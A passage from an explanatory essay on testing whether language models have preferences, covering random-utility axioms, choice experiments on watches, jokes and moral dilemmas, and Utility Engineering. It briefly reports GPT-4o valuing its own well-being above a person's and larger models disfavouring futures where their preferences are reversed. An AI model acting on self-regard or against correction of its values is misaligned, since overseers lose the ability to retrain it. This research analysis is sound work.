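| Tea alone | 1 − *P*(tea over coffee) − *P*(tea over water) + *P*(tea from all three) ≥ 0 | Tea ranks last |

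The first line always holds, and the next two are regularity. The last also follows from regularity, because we can rewrite its left side as

$$\big[P(\text{coffee over tea}) - P(\text{coffee from all three})\big] + \big[P(\text{water over tea}) - P(\text{water from all three})\big]$$

and regularity makes both brackets at least zero. With three options, regularity is therefore all that a mixture of rankings requires.

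The middle lines also give the probability of each ranking. The woman with changing tastes chooses tea with probability 0.7 when offered tea and coffee, and with probability 0.6 when water is offered too. The difference, 0.1, is the share of mornings on which she ranks water first, tea second and coffee third. With three options, the choice probabilities from every menu determine the whole mixture.

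Four options demand more. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee with probability 0.50. Adding water alone lowers the probability of tea to 0.30, and so does adding juice alone. Adding both lowers it to 0.05. Regularity allows this, since the probability only falls. But in a mixture of rankings, water can have displaced tea on only 20% of occasions and juice on another 20%, so together they can take at most 0.40, not 0.45. The Block-Marschak inequality for tea on the menu of tea and coffee detects the problem:

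$$0.50 - 0.30 - 0.30 + 0.05 = -0.05$$

*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) credits Block and Marschak with showing that every mixture must satisfy these inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if the choice probabilities on all menus satisfy every inequality, some mixture of rankings produces them exactly.

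A later proof by Samuel Fiorini shows why. Each ranking corresponds to a path from the full menu to the empty one that removes the best remaining option at each step. We can picture the total probability as one litre of water flowing through the network of all menus. The Block-Marschak sum for *a* and *M* is the amount of water that reaches *M* and leaves by removing *a*. If none of these amounts is negative, they form a proper flow, with as much water leaving each intermediate menu as enters it. Any such flow can be split into complete paths, and each path's share of the water is the probability of its ranking.

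### Distance to the nearest mixture

Sampling error can make the data violate an inequality even when a mixture of rankings is correct, so a test needs to measure the size of the violation. Each ranking gives a set of choice probabilities that can be represented as a point, and mixtures of rankings fill the space between these points. The economists Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye's test measures the distance from the data to the closest point in this region.

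In the taxi example, the taxi's probability is 0.50 without the decoy and 0.60 with it. The closest permitted probabilities put the taxi at about 0.54 on both menus, with small adjustments to the other options. If we square all the changes, add them up and take the square root, the distance is 0.09. To judge whether chance could explain this distance, researchers simulate the sampling error and compare the observed distance with the distances that error could produce.

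Eighteen options have about 6.4 quadrillion rankings, far too many to list, so Chang and colleagues use the Block-Marschak inequalities and the network of flows instead. This reduces the problem to about 2.4 million numbers. Falmagne's theorem requires data on every menu, so they fill in the missing probabilities with whatever values bring the data closest to a mixture of rankings. They use a different simulation procedure from Kitamura and Stoye's because it is easier to run.

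### Eighteen watches

Chang and colleagues applied this test to two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, mainly to demonstrate their method. The prompt told the model that it was buying one Apple Watch for itself, with its own money, and had to answer with a single number. The 18 watches differed in features such as size, colour and price. The researchers used 8,807 menus, made up of every pair and triple of watches and a 3% sample of the larger menus. They queried each model 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order, for a total of about 17.6 million answers per model.

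| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest mixture | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.9 to 14.8 | 5.5 to 9.0 |
| *p*-value | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Equivalent shift between two watches on every menu | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The test rejects every mixture of rankings for both models. The last row converts the distances into a more familiar unit. For GPT-6 Luna, the distance is equivalent to moving 10 percentage points from one watch to another on each of the 8,807 menus. The violations are therefore large enough to detect without a huge sample.

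Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek departs less from stochastic rationality than GPT-6 Luna does, but DeepSeek may simply choose more randomly. A model that chose entirely at random would have a distance of zero from stochastic rationality, because an even mixture of all rankings fits its choices perfectly. The widths of the confidence intervals, which depend on how much repeated answers vary, imply that two answers to the same menu differ roughly 70% of the time for DeepSeek and just under half the time for GPT-6 Luna.

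Position bias could also produce violations, and randomizing the order doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose a model ranks watch A above watch B and both far above watch C, but favours whichever watch comes first, enough to lift B above A but not to lift C above either. With A and B in random order, B comes first half the time, so the model chooses A with probability 1/2. If we add C, B comes first only a third of the time, and the probability of A rises to 2/3. Adding C, which the model never chooses, has raised A's share, although the model's ranking of the watches stayed the same. The same can happen in decoy experiments that randomize the order.

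The test therefore shows that no fixed mixture of rankings can fully explain these answers, but it doesn't identify the cause. The models also can't be imitating a population of shoppers who each keep one ranking across all menus. A model that accurately imitated real shoppers, including their decoy effects, could still fail the test.

### Fifty jokes and several rankings

Chawla and colleagues used only choices between pairs but tried to find the rankings in the mixture. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. Each pair appeared in four versions of the prompt and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

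They first tested strong transitivity by measuring how far the probabilities fell short of what it requires, averaged over all sets of three items. They compared this shortfall with what sampling noise would produce if each item had a single score. To check that the prompts weren't responsible, they repeated the test for each combination of prompt and order. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the shortfall was significantly larger than sampling noise would produce, by between 0.0002 and 0.09 in the typical condition.

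Fixing the order doesn't rule out position bias, however, because the item with the lower number in the data set then always comes first, or always second. Suppose jokes 1, 2 and 3 have fixed scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first position adds 1 nat. With the lower number first, the model chooses joke 1 over joke 2 with probability 0.65, joke 2 over joke 3 with probability 0.77, and joke 1 over joke 3 with probability 0.69. Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.77. Averaging both orders removes violations of this kind. Chawla and colleagues also found significant violations in nearly all of their pooled data, so this simple position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

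They describe the result as a rejection of random utility models, but their definition covers only utility models with independent noise, which imply strong transitivity. Random utility models in general don't imply it, and the adviser with a different favourite meeting place each day is a counterexample.

The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random utility model. It supposes that several sets of scores exist and that chance picks one for each answer:

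$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

Here π<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability of using the *k*th set of scores, and θ<sub>*ik*</sub> is item *i*'s score in that set. With probability α<sub>*k*</sub>, the choice is a coin toss. Otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding Gumbel noise to each set of scores gives a distribution over rankings, and a coin toss is equivalent to drawing a ranking uniformly at random, so the formula is a mixture of rankings.

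Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five sets of scores and estimated the effective number for each model. Two equally likely sets count as 2, and a set with very little weight adds almost nothing to the count.

| Effective number of sets | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
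| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

For comparison, people's answers about the runaway car gave 2.57. The largest set, with 59% of the weight, favored sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored sparing doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. Gemma 4's single set resembled the largest human set, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

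To check that the extra sets of scores weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues predicted the answers for pairs they had left out of the fitting. The mixture did as well as or better than a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. This supports using more than one set of scores, but they compared the mixture only with models that use a single set, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from a model whose noise is correlated across items.

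The mixture also leaves some violations of strong transitivity unexplained. In eight of the 28 cases, the fit used essentially one set of scores, which can't produce such violations, but the models still violated strong transitivity in those cases, and OLMo's answers about half-lives had one of the larger shortfalls.

Several sets of scores don't always represent several points of view, either. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third among the cities in two sets with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main set. Denver is the 19th largest American city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and apply the idea of plural values only to tasks such as the runaway car.

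These results are consistent with the rejection of every mixture in the watch experiment. The models and tasks were different, and pairwise choices can't reveal a violation of regularity. A mixture that fits every pair may still fail to fit choices from larger menus.

### Different mixtures, identical choices

Even a perfect fit wouldn't tell us which rankings are in the mixture. The standard example uses four options and two different mixtures, each with two equally likely rankings:

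| | First ranking (probability 1/2) | Second ranking (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | tea, coffee, water, juice | coffee, tea, juice, water |
| Mixture 2 | tea, coffee, juice, water | coffee, tea, water, juice |

Both mixtures produce the same choice probabilities on every menu, so more choice data can't help distinguish them. If tea and coffee are both available, each has a probability of 1/2. If only one of them is available, the chooser always takes it. If only water and juice are available, each has a probability of 1/2.

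In the picture of flowing water, two streams meet at the menu of water and juice and then separate, and the flow doesn't show how much of each outgoing stream came from each incoming one. Any blend of the two mixtures also fits the same choices, so infinitely many mixtures fit them.

The mixtures still describe different types of chooser. In the first, the type that prefers tea to coffee also prefers water to juice, while in the second it prefers juice to water. The choice probabilities show how often each taste occurs but not which tastes belong together, so they don't identify perspectives in the ordinary sense of coherent sets of tastes or values.

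Pairwise data narrow down the possible mixtures even less. If someone chooses each drink in every pair of three drinks with probability 1/2, all six rankings may be equally likely, or the person may alternate between one ranking and its reverse. Chawla and colleagues can report particular sets of scores only because they assume that there are few sets and that each follows the Bradley-Terry formula. On artificial data generated from these same assumptions, their method recovered up to four sets well but did worse with five, and four of their 28 estimates of the number of sets are above four. The test shows only that the method can find such sets when they exist.

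This matters for Chawla and colleagues' description of a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which different perspectives take turns to answer. They say they mean only that the model behaves as if it had several rankings, but different mixtures of rankings can fit the same answers. One set of scores that favors both sparing children and sacrificing executives might summarize the answers well, although another mixture would assign those two leanings to separate rankings.

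Asking a model for both choices in the same conversation could provide the missing information. If it chose between tea and coffee and then between water and juice, the first mixture predicts that whenever it picked tea it would also pick water, and the second that it would pick juice. These predictions assume that the same ranking determines both answers. But a language model's first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second, which could by itself make the answers correlate. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity instead.

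## Which tests would separate a preference from a forecast or a habit?

A system can satisfy all the axioms without preferring anything, and a system with clear aims can violate them all. To see what each axiom rules out, imagine five systems:

- A noisy maximizer has a fixed utility for each drink, adds independent Gumbel noise to each utility, and takes the drink with the highest total.
- A first-option picker takes whatever the prompt lists first. The experimenter lists the drinks in random order.
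- A population predictor gives each answer the probability that a random member of some public would give it. Every member of this public has a firm ranking of the drinks.
- A fact estimator names the city on the menu that it estimates to be the largest. Its estimates have independent Gumbel errors, drawn afresh for each question.
- A purposeful chooser always has an aim, but the aim depends on what is on offer.

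| System | IIA | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximizer | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| First-option picker | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Population predictor | may fail | may fail | may fail | passes |
| Fact estimator | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Purposeful chooser | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

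The fact estimator gets the same results as the noisy maximizer because the formulas are identical, with estimated sizes in place of utilities. If the noise were Gaussian, both would fail IIA slightly.

The first-option picker takes each drink with probability 1/2 from any pair and 1/3 from the full menu, because each drink comes first equally often. The odds between any two drinks are always 1 to 1, so IIA holds. Pairwise probabilities of 1/2 satisfy even strong transitivity. The Block-Marschak sums are also positive. For example, the probability of tea falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when water joins tea and coffee, and the difference, 1/6, is the probability of the ranking water, tea, coffee. Each of the other five rankings also has probability 1/6.

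For the population predictor, suppose the public consists of three groups:

| Share of the public | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | tea, coffee, water |
| 35% | coffee, water, tea |
| 25% | water, tea, coffee |

The predictor takes tea over coffee with probability 0.65, coffee over water with probability 0.75, and water over tea with probability 0.60. These majorities form a cycle, so weak transitivity fails. IIA fails too, because the odds of tea to coffee are 65 to 35 when only those two are offered but 40 to 35 on the full menu, a drop in log odds from 0.62 to 0.13 nats. Yet a mixture of rankings fits the choices exactly, and the Block-Marschak sums recover the three groups with the correct shares, even though none of the three rankings is the predictor's own.

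The purposeful chooser might be a woman who always takes tea over coffee because that pair makes her think about sleep, coffee over water because that pair makes her think about staying alert, and water over tea because that pair makes her think about the price. She has a reason for every choice, but no mixture of rankings can produce this cycle. Since she always takes tea over coffee and coffee over water, every ranking in the mixture would have to put tea above water.

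The mixture test therefore excludes only the purposeful chooser, which is one of the two systems with aims. IIA and weak transitivity also exclude some population predictors, but not a predictor of people who all choose with the same Luce strengths. No axiom excludes the first-option picker or the fact estimator, so researchers have to change something other than the menu to exclude them.

### Changing the order, the label and the speaker

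Analysing each order of presentation separately reveals a model that always picks the first option, because it chooses tea every time tea comes first and never when tea comes second.

Pooling data from both presentation orders can hide a habit of choosing the first option. Suppose tea has an advantage of 0.85 nats over coffee, and being listed first adds 3 nats to an option's log-odds. The model then chooses tea with probability 0.98 when tea comes first and 0.10 when coffee does. Pooling the two orders gives 0.54, or log-odds of 0.17, so a strong habit combined with a moderate leaning looks like near-indifference. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders recovers the 0.85.

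If "A" always labels the first option, averaging in this way can't distinguish a habit of choosing a position from a habit of choosing a letter. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results, which suggests that position matters more than the letter. Six of their seven open-weight models favoured the first option.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a wider range of changes on five older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four ordered answers. Some prompts reversed the order of the answers, and others asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114,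 the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data.

They then looked for preferences that a model might show without stating them. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged which applicant to favour. There were 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues changed the task in four ways and checked whether the average judgement shifted:

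| Change | Dimensions with a significant shift, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Rating each letter separately instead of comparing them | 3 |
| Using a scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 |
| Playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 |

The shift wasn't significant in 10 of the 24 cases, so the format didn't entirely determine the models' leanings. Changing the number of points on the scale shouldn't affect a preference, but a person with real preferences might well reach a different view after writing out reasons.

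The change of role is more useful because it can separate forecasts from preferences. Khan and colleagues assume that the three roles should lead to the same judgement of a letter. A model that applied its own preferences in every role would meet this expectation, but one that forecast what each kind of person would say could easily give different judgements. The shifts are therefore some evidence of forecasting, although a model that follows an instruction to play a part would also shift, whatever its own preferences.

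A model that forecasts people's answers should also be accurate when the prompt names the population. Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the typical distance between two countries. With prompts optimized on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.94. But the models answered at temperature 0, which returns only the most probable answer, so even an accurate predictor could have a high ratio. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 55% in another. If "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the countries' averages differ by 0.05. A perfect predictor at temperature 0 would answer "agree" for both, which is 0.40 away from the first country's average, eight times the distance between the countries. To test a forecast fairly, researchers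 have to compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer.

### Facts as a control

Changing the order or the speaker doesn't affect the fact estimator's answers, so we need a second question about the same items to tell it apart from a chooser with preferences. For example, we could ask a model which of two cities it would rather visit, and then which has more inhabitants. If the two questions produced almost the same ranking of cities, the apparent preference might be an estimate of population.

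The same method works for forecasts. After asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers, we could ask it which one most people would prefer. If the two answers matched on every pair, the model might still share the public's tastes, but the experiment would give us no reason to think so. Stable differences between the two rankings would make it harder to explain the first as a forecast of what most people prefer.

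Questions with right answers also show how much inconsistency to expect when preferences aren't involved. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested violated strong transitivity when comparing city sizes and half-lives too, so violations in a moral task could come from gaps in knowledge or flaws in the method rather than from conflicting values.

### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case that language models have preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary models of widely varying size.

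They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome's utility varies at random around its own mean, with its own variance. For two outcomes *x* and *y*, let *d* be the mean utility of *x* minus that of *y*, and let *s* be the square root of the sum of their variances. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below *z*. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, far more than anyone needs to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues therefore began with a random selection of pairs, fitted the model, and then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

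The fitted model has 1,000 parameters, two for each outcome, so it could easily fail to predict the held-out pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose steadily with the size of the language model. The larger language models also answered more decisively, and their preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

These results rule out a model that always picks the first option. With both orders pooled, its choices would be equivalent to coin tosses, which no utility model can predict better than chance and which form cycles 25% of the time. The rise in decisiveness is harder to interpret because Mazeika and colleagues pooled the two orders by adding up the answers, which makes a position habit look like indifference. Larger models may therefore seem more decisive partly because their position habits are weaker.

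Held-out accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. The outcomes include a kayak and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and any system that knows roughly what people want can predict the choice between them. A prediction counts as correct if it gives the more frequent choice a probability above 0.5, so 0.51 counts as much as 0.99.

Chawla and colleagues cite the study by Mazeika and colleagues as an example of the approach their tests reject, in which a single ranking with independent noise explains every choice. But their tests assume that the noise has the same distribution for every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance. Suppose a kayak, a horse and a flat in New York have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The variance is 0.5 for the kayak and the horse and 8.5 for the flat, perhaps because the flat's value depends heavily on the details the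 language model fills in. The language model then chooses the kayak over the horse with probability 0.84, the horse over the flat with probability 0.63, and the kayak over the flat with probability 0.75. Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.84, the larger of the first two. So a chooser with one ranking of mean utilities can violate strong transitivity, and such violations don't refute the Gaussian model. The Gaussian model does imply weak transitivity, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen with probability above 1/2.

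### Do the utilities combine with beliefs?

If preferences are mental causes of choice, they should combine with beliefs about what leads to what. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in two ways.

One test uses lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For a chooser who maximizes expected utility, this lottery's utility lies halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes. Other questions leave the probabilities unstated. For the same chooser, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be an average of the utilities of wins by the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. In both cases, the gap between the estimated utility and the weighted average shrank as language models became more capable. When the probabilities were unstated, the correlation between this gap and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was −0.68. The fitted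 utility model doesn't guarantee this result, because it estimates utilities from how often choices vary and doesn't require a lottery's utility to equal the weighted average.

The other test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, one starting situation might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If only the endings matter, and the good one is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern more closely. When Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, the fit stayed poor, so the formula's flexibility can't explain the closer fit.

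They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate each outcome's mean utility and variance. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. This shows that information about the ranking is present before the model answers, but not that it causes the answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether the choice changed. A similar probe might also find estimated populations in a model that compares cities, so finding such a quantity doesn't show that it represents a preference.

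These results are stronger evidence than the axioms alone, because the first-option picker fails the tests and a fact estimator would need to estimate something very like value. They don't rule out the population predictor, because people also value things as means to ends and weight outcomes roughly by their probability. A good forecast of what a sensible person would answer should therefore show the same patterns.

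The study found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable. This finding fits this explanation well, because increasingly accurate forecasts of the same public would converge. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data are responsible.

Other findings fit less well with a forecast of what a typical American would say. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and larger models tended to rate a future lower the more their preferences had reversed in it. However, the prompts address the model as "you", and a forecast of how an artificial intelligence would answer, based on stories and articles about AI, might include both leanings.

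### Raising the stakes

A preference should respond to how much of something is on offer, whereas a habit of picking the first option shouldn't. The most direct test is to vary the amounts. Mazeika and colleagues did this to estimate exchange rates between goods. They fitted the utility of *N* units of a good *X* with

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

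An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a mild bias, because the rate depends on the slope *a* as well as on the gap between countries. Suppose both countries have the same slope, and saving Japanese lives always has a utility 0.23 higher than saving the same number of American lives. The exchange rate is then exp(0.23/*a*). If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses Japan 59% of the time when the numbers are equal.

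| Slope *a* | Choice of Japan when the numbers are equal | American lives equivalent to one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 10 |

A slight national leaning produces a huge exchange rate if the model hardly responds to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curves often fit very well, and they drop goods whose curves fit badly. But a good fit shows only that the curve has the right shape. A nearly flat curve can also fit well, and it would be evidence that the number of lives barely affects the model's choices.

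They also asked the model to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. People discount future rewards in much the same way. The answers change with the amount and the delay, as a preference should, but a model that accurately predicted people's choices would produce the same curve.

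All of these stakes are hypothetical. A model that chooses the $1,000 doesn't receive it, so the experiment measures how the model answers questions about money and lives rather than what it would give up.

### Allowing no preference

Preferences should also survive a change in the type of question. Khan and colleagues applied this test to the result about nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and at the same temperature as the original study. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and another a four-point scale without it.

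On the four-point scale, GPT-4o's answers favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On the five-point scale, its answer was "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking comes largely from forcing a choice.

The comparison isn't exact, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities and calculating exchange rates. A neutral answer also doesn't prove complete indifference. A chooser might report a preference only when the utilities differ by at least 1. With a gap of 0.23, it would always answer "No preference" if that option were available, but would still choose Japan 59% of the time if it weren't. Developers may also have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives have equal value. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and they considered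 the forced choices more revealing.

Both sets of results could therefore come from a weak leaning that the model overrides or doesn't report when it can decline to choose, or from a ranking that exists only in answers to forced choices. One way to decide between these explanations would be to test whether the forced-choice ranking predicts what the model does in a task where it has to act, such as dividing a relief budget among countries. If it did, the forced choices would have measured something more general than how the model answers such questions. If the model divided the budget equally or favoured countries in a different order, calling the ranking a set of values would be misleading.

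A neutral option can matter in other experiments too. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose between difficult alternatives, especially ethical ones, and may generate text describing their choice as random. Forcing an answer in these cases adds choices with that description to the data.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who make such measurements register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, and that others deliberately search for formats that reverse the result. They don't claim that the measurements are worthless. They also tested whether a culture's position on a few dimensions predicts its position on the rest. When only one or two dimensions were known, the predictions were little better than random guesses for both language models and people, so failing this test is not evidence that a model lacks preferences.

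### Stated and acted choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. Mazeika and colleagues class the models' forced choices as stated preferences. To test whether the fitted utilities also guide other behaviour, they asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time.

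The strength of this result depends on how many options each question had, since chance would give 10% with ten options and 50% with two. The result does show that the ranking extends beyond prompts with two labelled options, which counts against the explanation that the model habitually picks certain letters or positions. But a model that names a painting to save is still only stating a choice, not acting on it.

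Another test is to change a model's choices through training and check whether its answers to open questions change to match. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open questions matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still used its utilities when answering freely. It would be a strong sign if training had substantially changed the utilities of the options in those questions, since the free answers would then have followed the new ranking. If those utilities had hardly changed, the 30.0% might reflect leanings the model already had.

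A choice counts as acted on only if the options have different consequences. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by making models carry out the tasks they picked, though the consequences were confined to the conversation. Researchers could add a drawback to the preferred task, such as extra length. A model that says it prefers writing poems to sorting lists, but switches to sorting whenever the poem has to be slightly longer, has at most a weak preference. If a model accepts longer poems up to about the same length in every format, it behaves as if the poem has a definite value.

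A model that gives something up to get an option may still be predicting what people would choose, because people also give things up for what they enjoy. But a forecast of other people's behaviour should change when the prompt describes different people, while the model's own preferences over tasks should not. Combining the sacrifice test with a change in the people described would therefore be more informative than either test alone.

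### Separating a model's choices from its user's

A further problem arises when someone delegates a choice to a language model. The choices may reflect the user's tastes, the model's own, or a combination. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to separate them with the Luce rule. Suppose the user has strengths *u* and the AI, if left to itself, has strengths *v*. The AI defers to the user with probability α and otherwise follows its own strengths:

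$$A(x \text{ from } M) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} u(y)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} v(y)}$$

Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance and the similarity of *u* and *v* its alignment. An AI that always defers to the user makes the same choices as one that shares the user's tastes. If compliance drops slightly, the AI that shares the user's tastes still chooses what the user would, but a deferring AI with opposite tastes starts to choose badly for the user.

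One of Suleymanov's examples, with drinks in place of abstract options, has user strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water, AI strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and compliance of 1/2:

| | User | AI left to itself | Observed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea from all three | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Coffee from all three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Water from all three | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tea from tea and coffee | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

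The observed odds of tea to coffee are 1 to 1 on the full menu and 7 to 8 in the pair, so IIA fails. The AI picks water mostly when it is choosing for itself, so when it picks tea or coffee from the full menu, it is deferring to the user 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% when water isn't available. The user prefers tea to coffee, so adding water raises the odds of tea over coffee.

Suleymanov proves that such a mixture satisfies IIA only if α is 0 or 1 or the two sets of strengths are proportional. A violation therefore reveals that two different sets of strengths are at work, and its size reveals α. Write *A* for the observed AI's probabilities and *H* for the user's, with subscripts *S* for the full menu and *T* for the pair, and *t* and *c* for tea and coffee. Then

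$$\alpha = \frac{A_S(t)A_T(c) - A_S(c)A_T(t)}{A_S(t)H_T(c) - A_S(c)H_T(t) + H_S(t)A_T(c) - H_S(c)A_T(t)}$$

The numerator is zero when the AI's odds of tea to coffee are the same on both menus. In the example, the numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so α = 1/2. Subtracting the user's share from the observed probabilities and rescaling gives the AI's own probabilities. For tea on the full menu, this is (0.33 − 0.5 × 0.50)/0.5, or 0.17.

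If the AI's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but differ from the user's, the AI must be ignoring the user. If they satisfy IIA and match the user's, further choice data can't show whether the AI is compliant or aligned.

Without data on the user's choices, at least four options are needed to identify the model's parameters. With three options, all the menus together provide five independent choice probabilities, and the model has five parameters: two ratios of strengths for the user, two for the AI, and α. With four options, there are 17 independent probabilities and seven parameters. Suleymanov's method then finds several candidate strengths for each option and keeps those that imply the same α throughout.

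Even so, the method can't determine which strengths belong to whom. In the four-option example, an AI that follows one set of tastes 75% of the time and another 25% might be following mostly the user's tastes or mostly its own. The method also works only for nearly all parameter values. If α is exactly 1/2, for example, it can't use α to match strengths across options.

These results are theorems about exact probabilities, and Suleymanov doesn't apply them to a real model. The violations may be hard to measure in practice. In the three-drink example, an experimenter who could only sample answers would need about 2,250 from each of the two menus to put the numerator two standard errors from zero.

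Suleymanov's assumptions are more of a problem. The AI's choices must follow the Luce rule, and so must the user's, or at least the AI's estimate of them. Compliance must also stay the same on every menu, but an AI might defer more readily when the user feels strongly or when a wrong choice could do harm. With data on the user, these assumptions are partly testable, because every pair of options whose odds shift must give the same α. But choices that mix two Luce rules must also fit a mixture of rankings, and the experiment with 18 watches rejected every such mixture for both of its language models. That experiment involved no user, but a model that showed the same faults when choosing for someone else wouldn't satisfy the assumptions.

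The formula can also make a habit look like a preference. Suppose an AI defers to the user half the time and otherwise takes the first drink in a randomly ordered list. With the same user as before, it chooses tea, coffee and water from the full menu with probabilities 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, and tea over coffee with probability 0.55. The formula gives α = 1/2 and equal strengths for the AI's own preferences, as if the AI had considered the drinks and found them equally good.

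A forecast can be mistaken for a preference in the same way. Suppose an AI predicts the choices of a population in which half the people have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water, and the other half have strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Its choices would match the observed AI's in every menu. If the user belonged to the first half, the formula would describe the predictor as an AI that defers to the user half the time and has tastes opposite to the user's.
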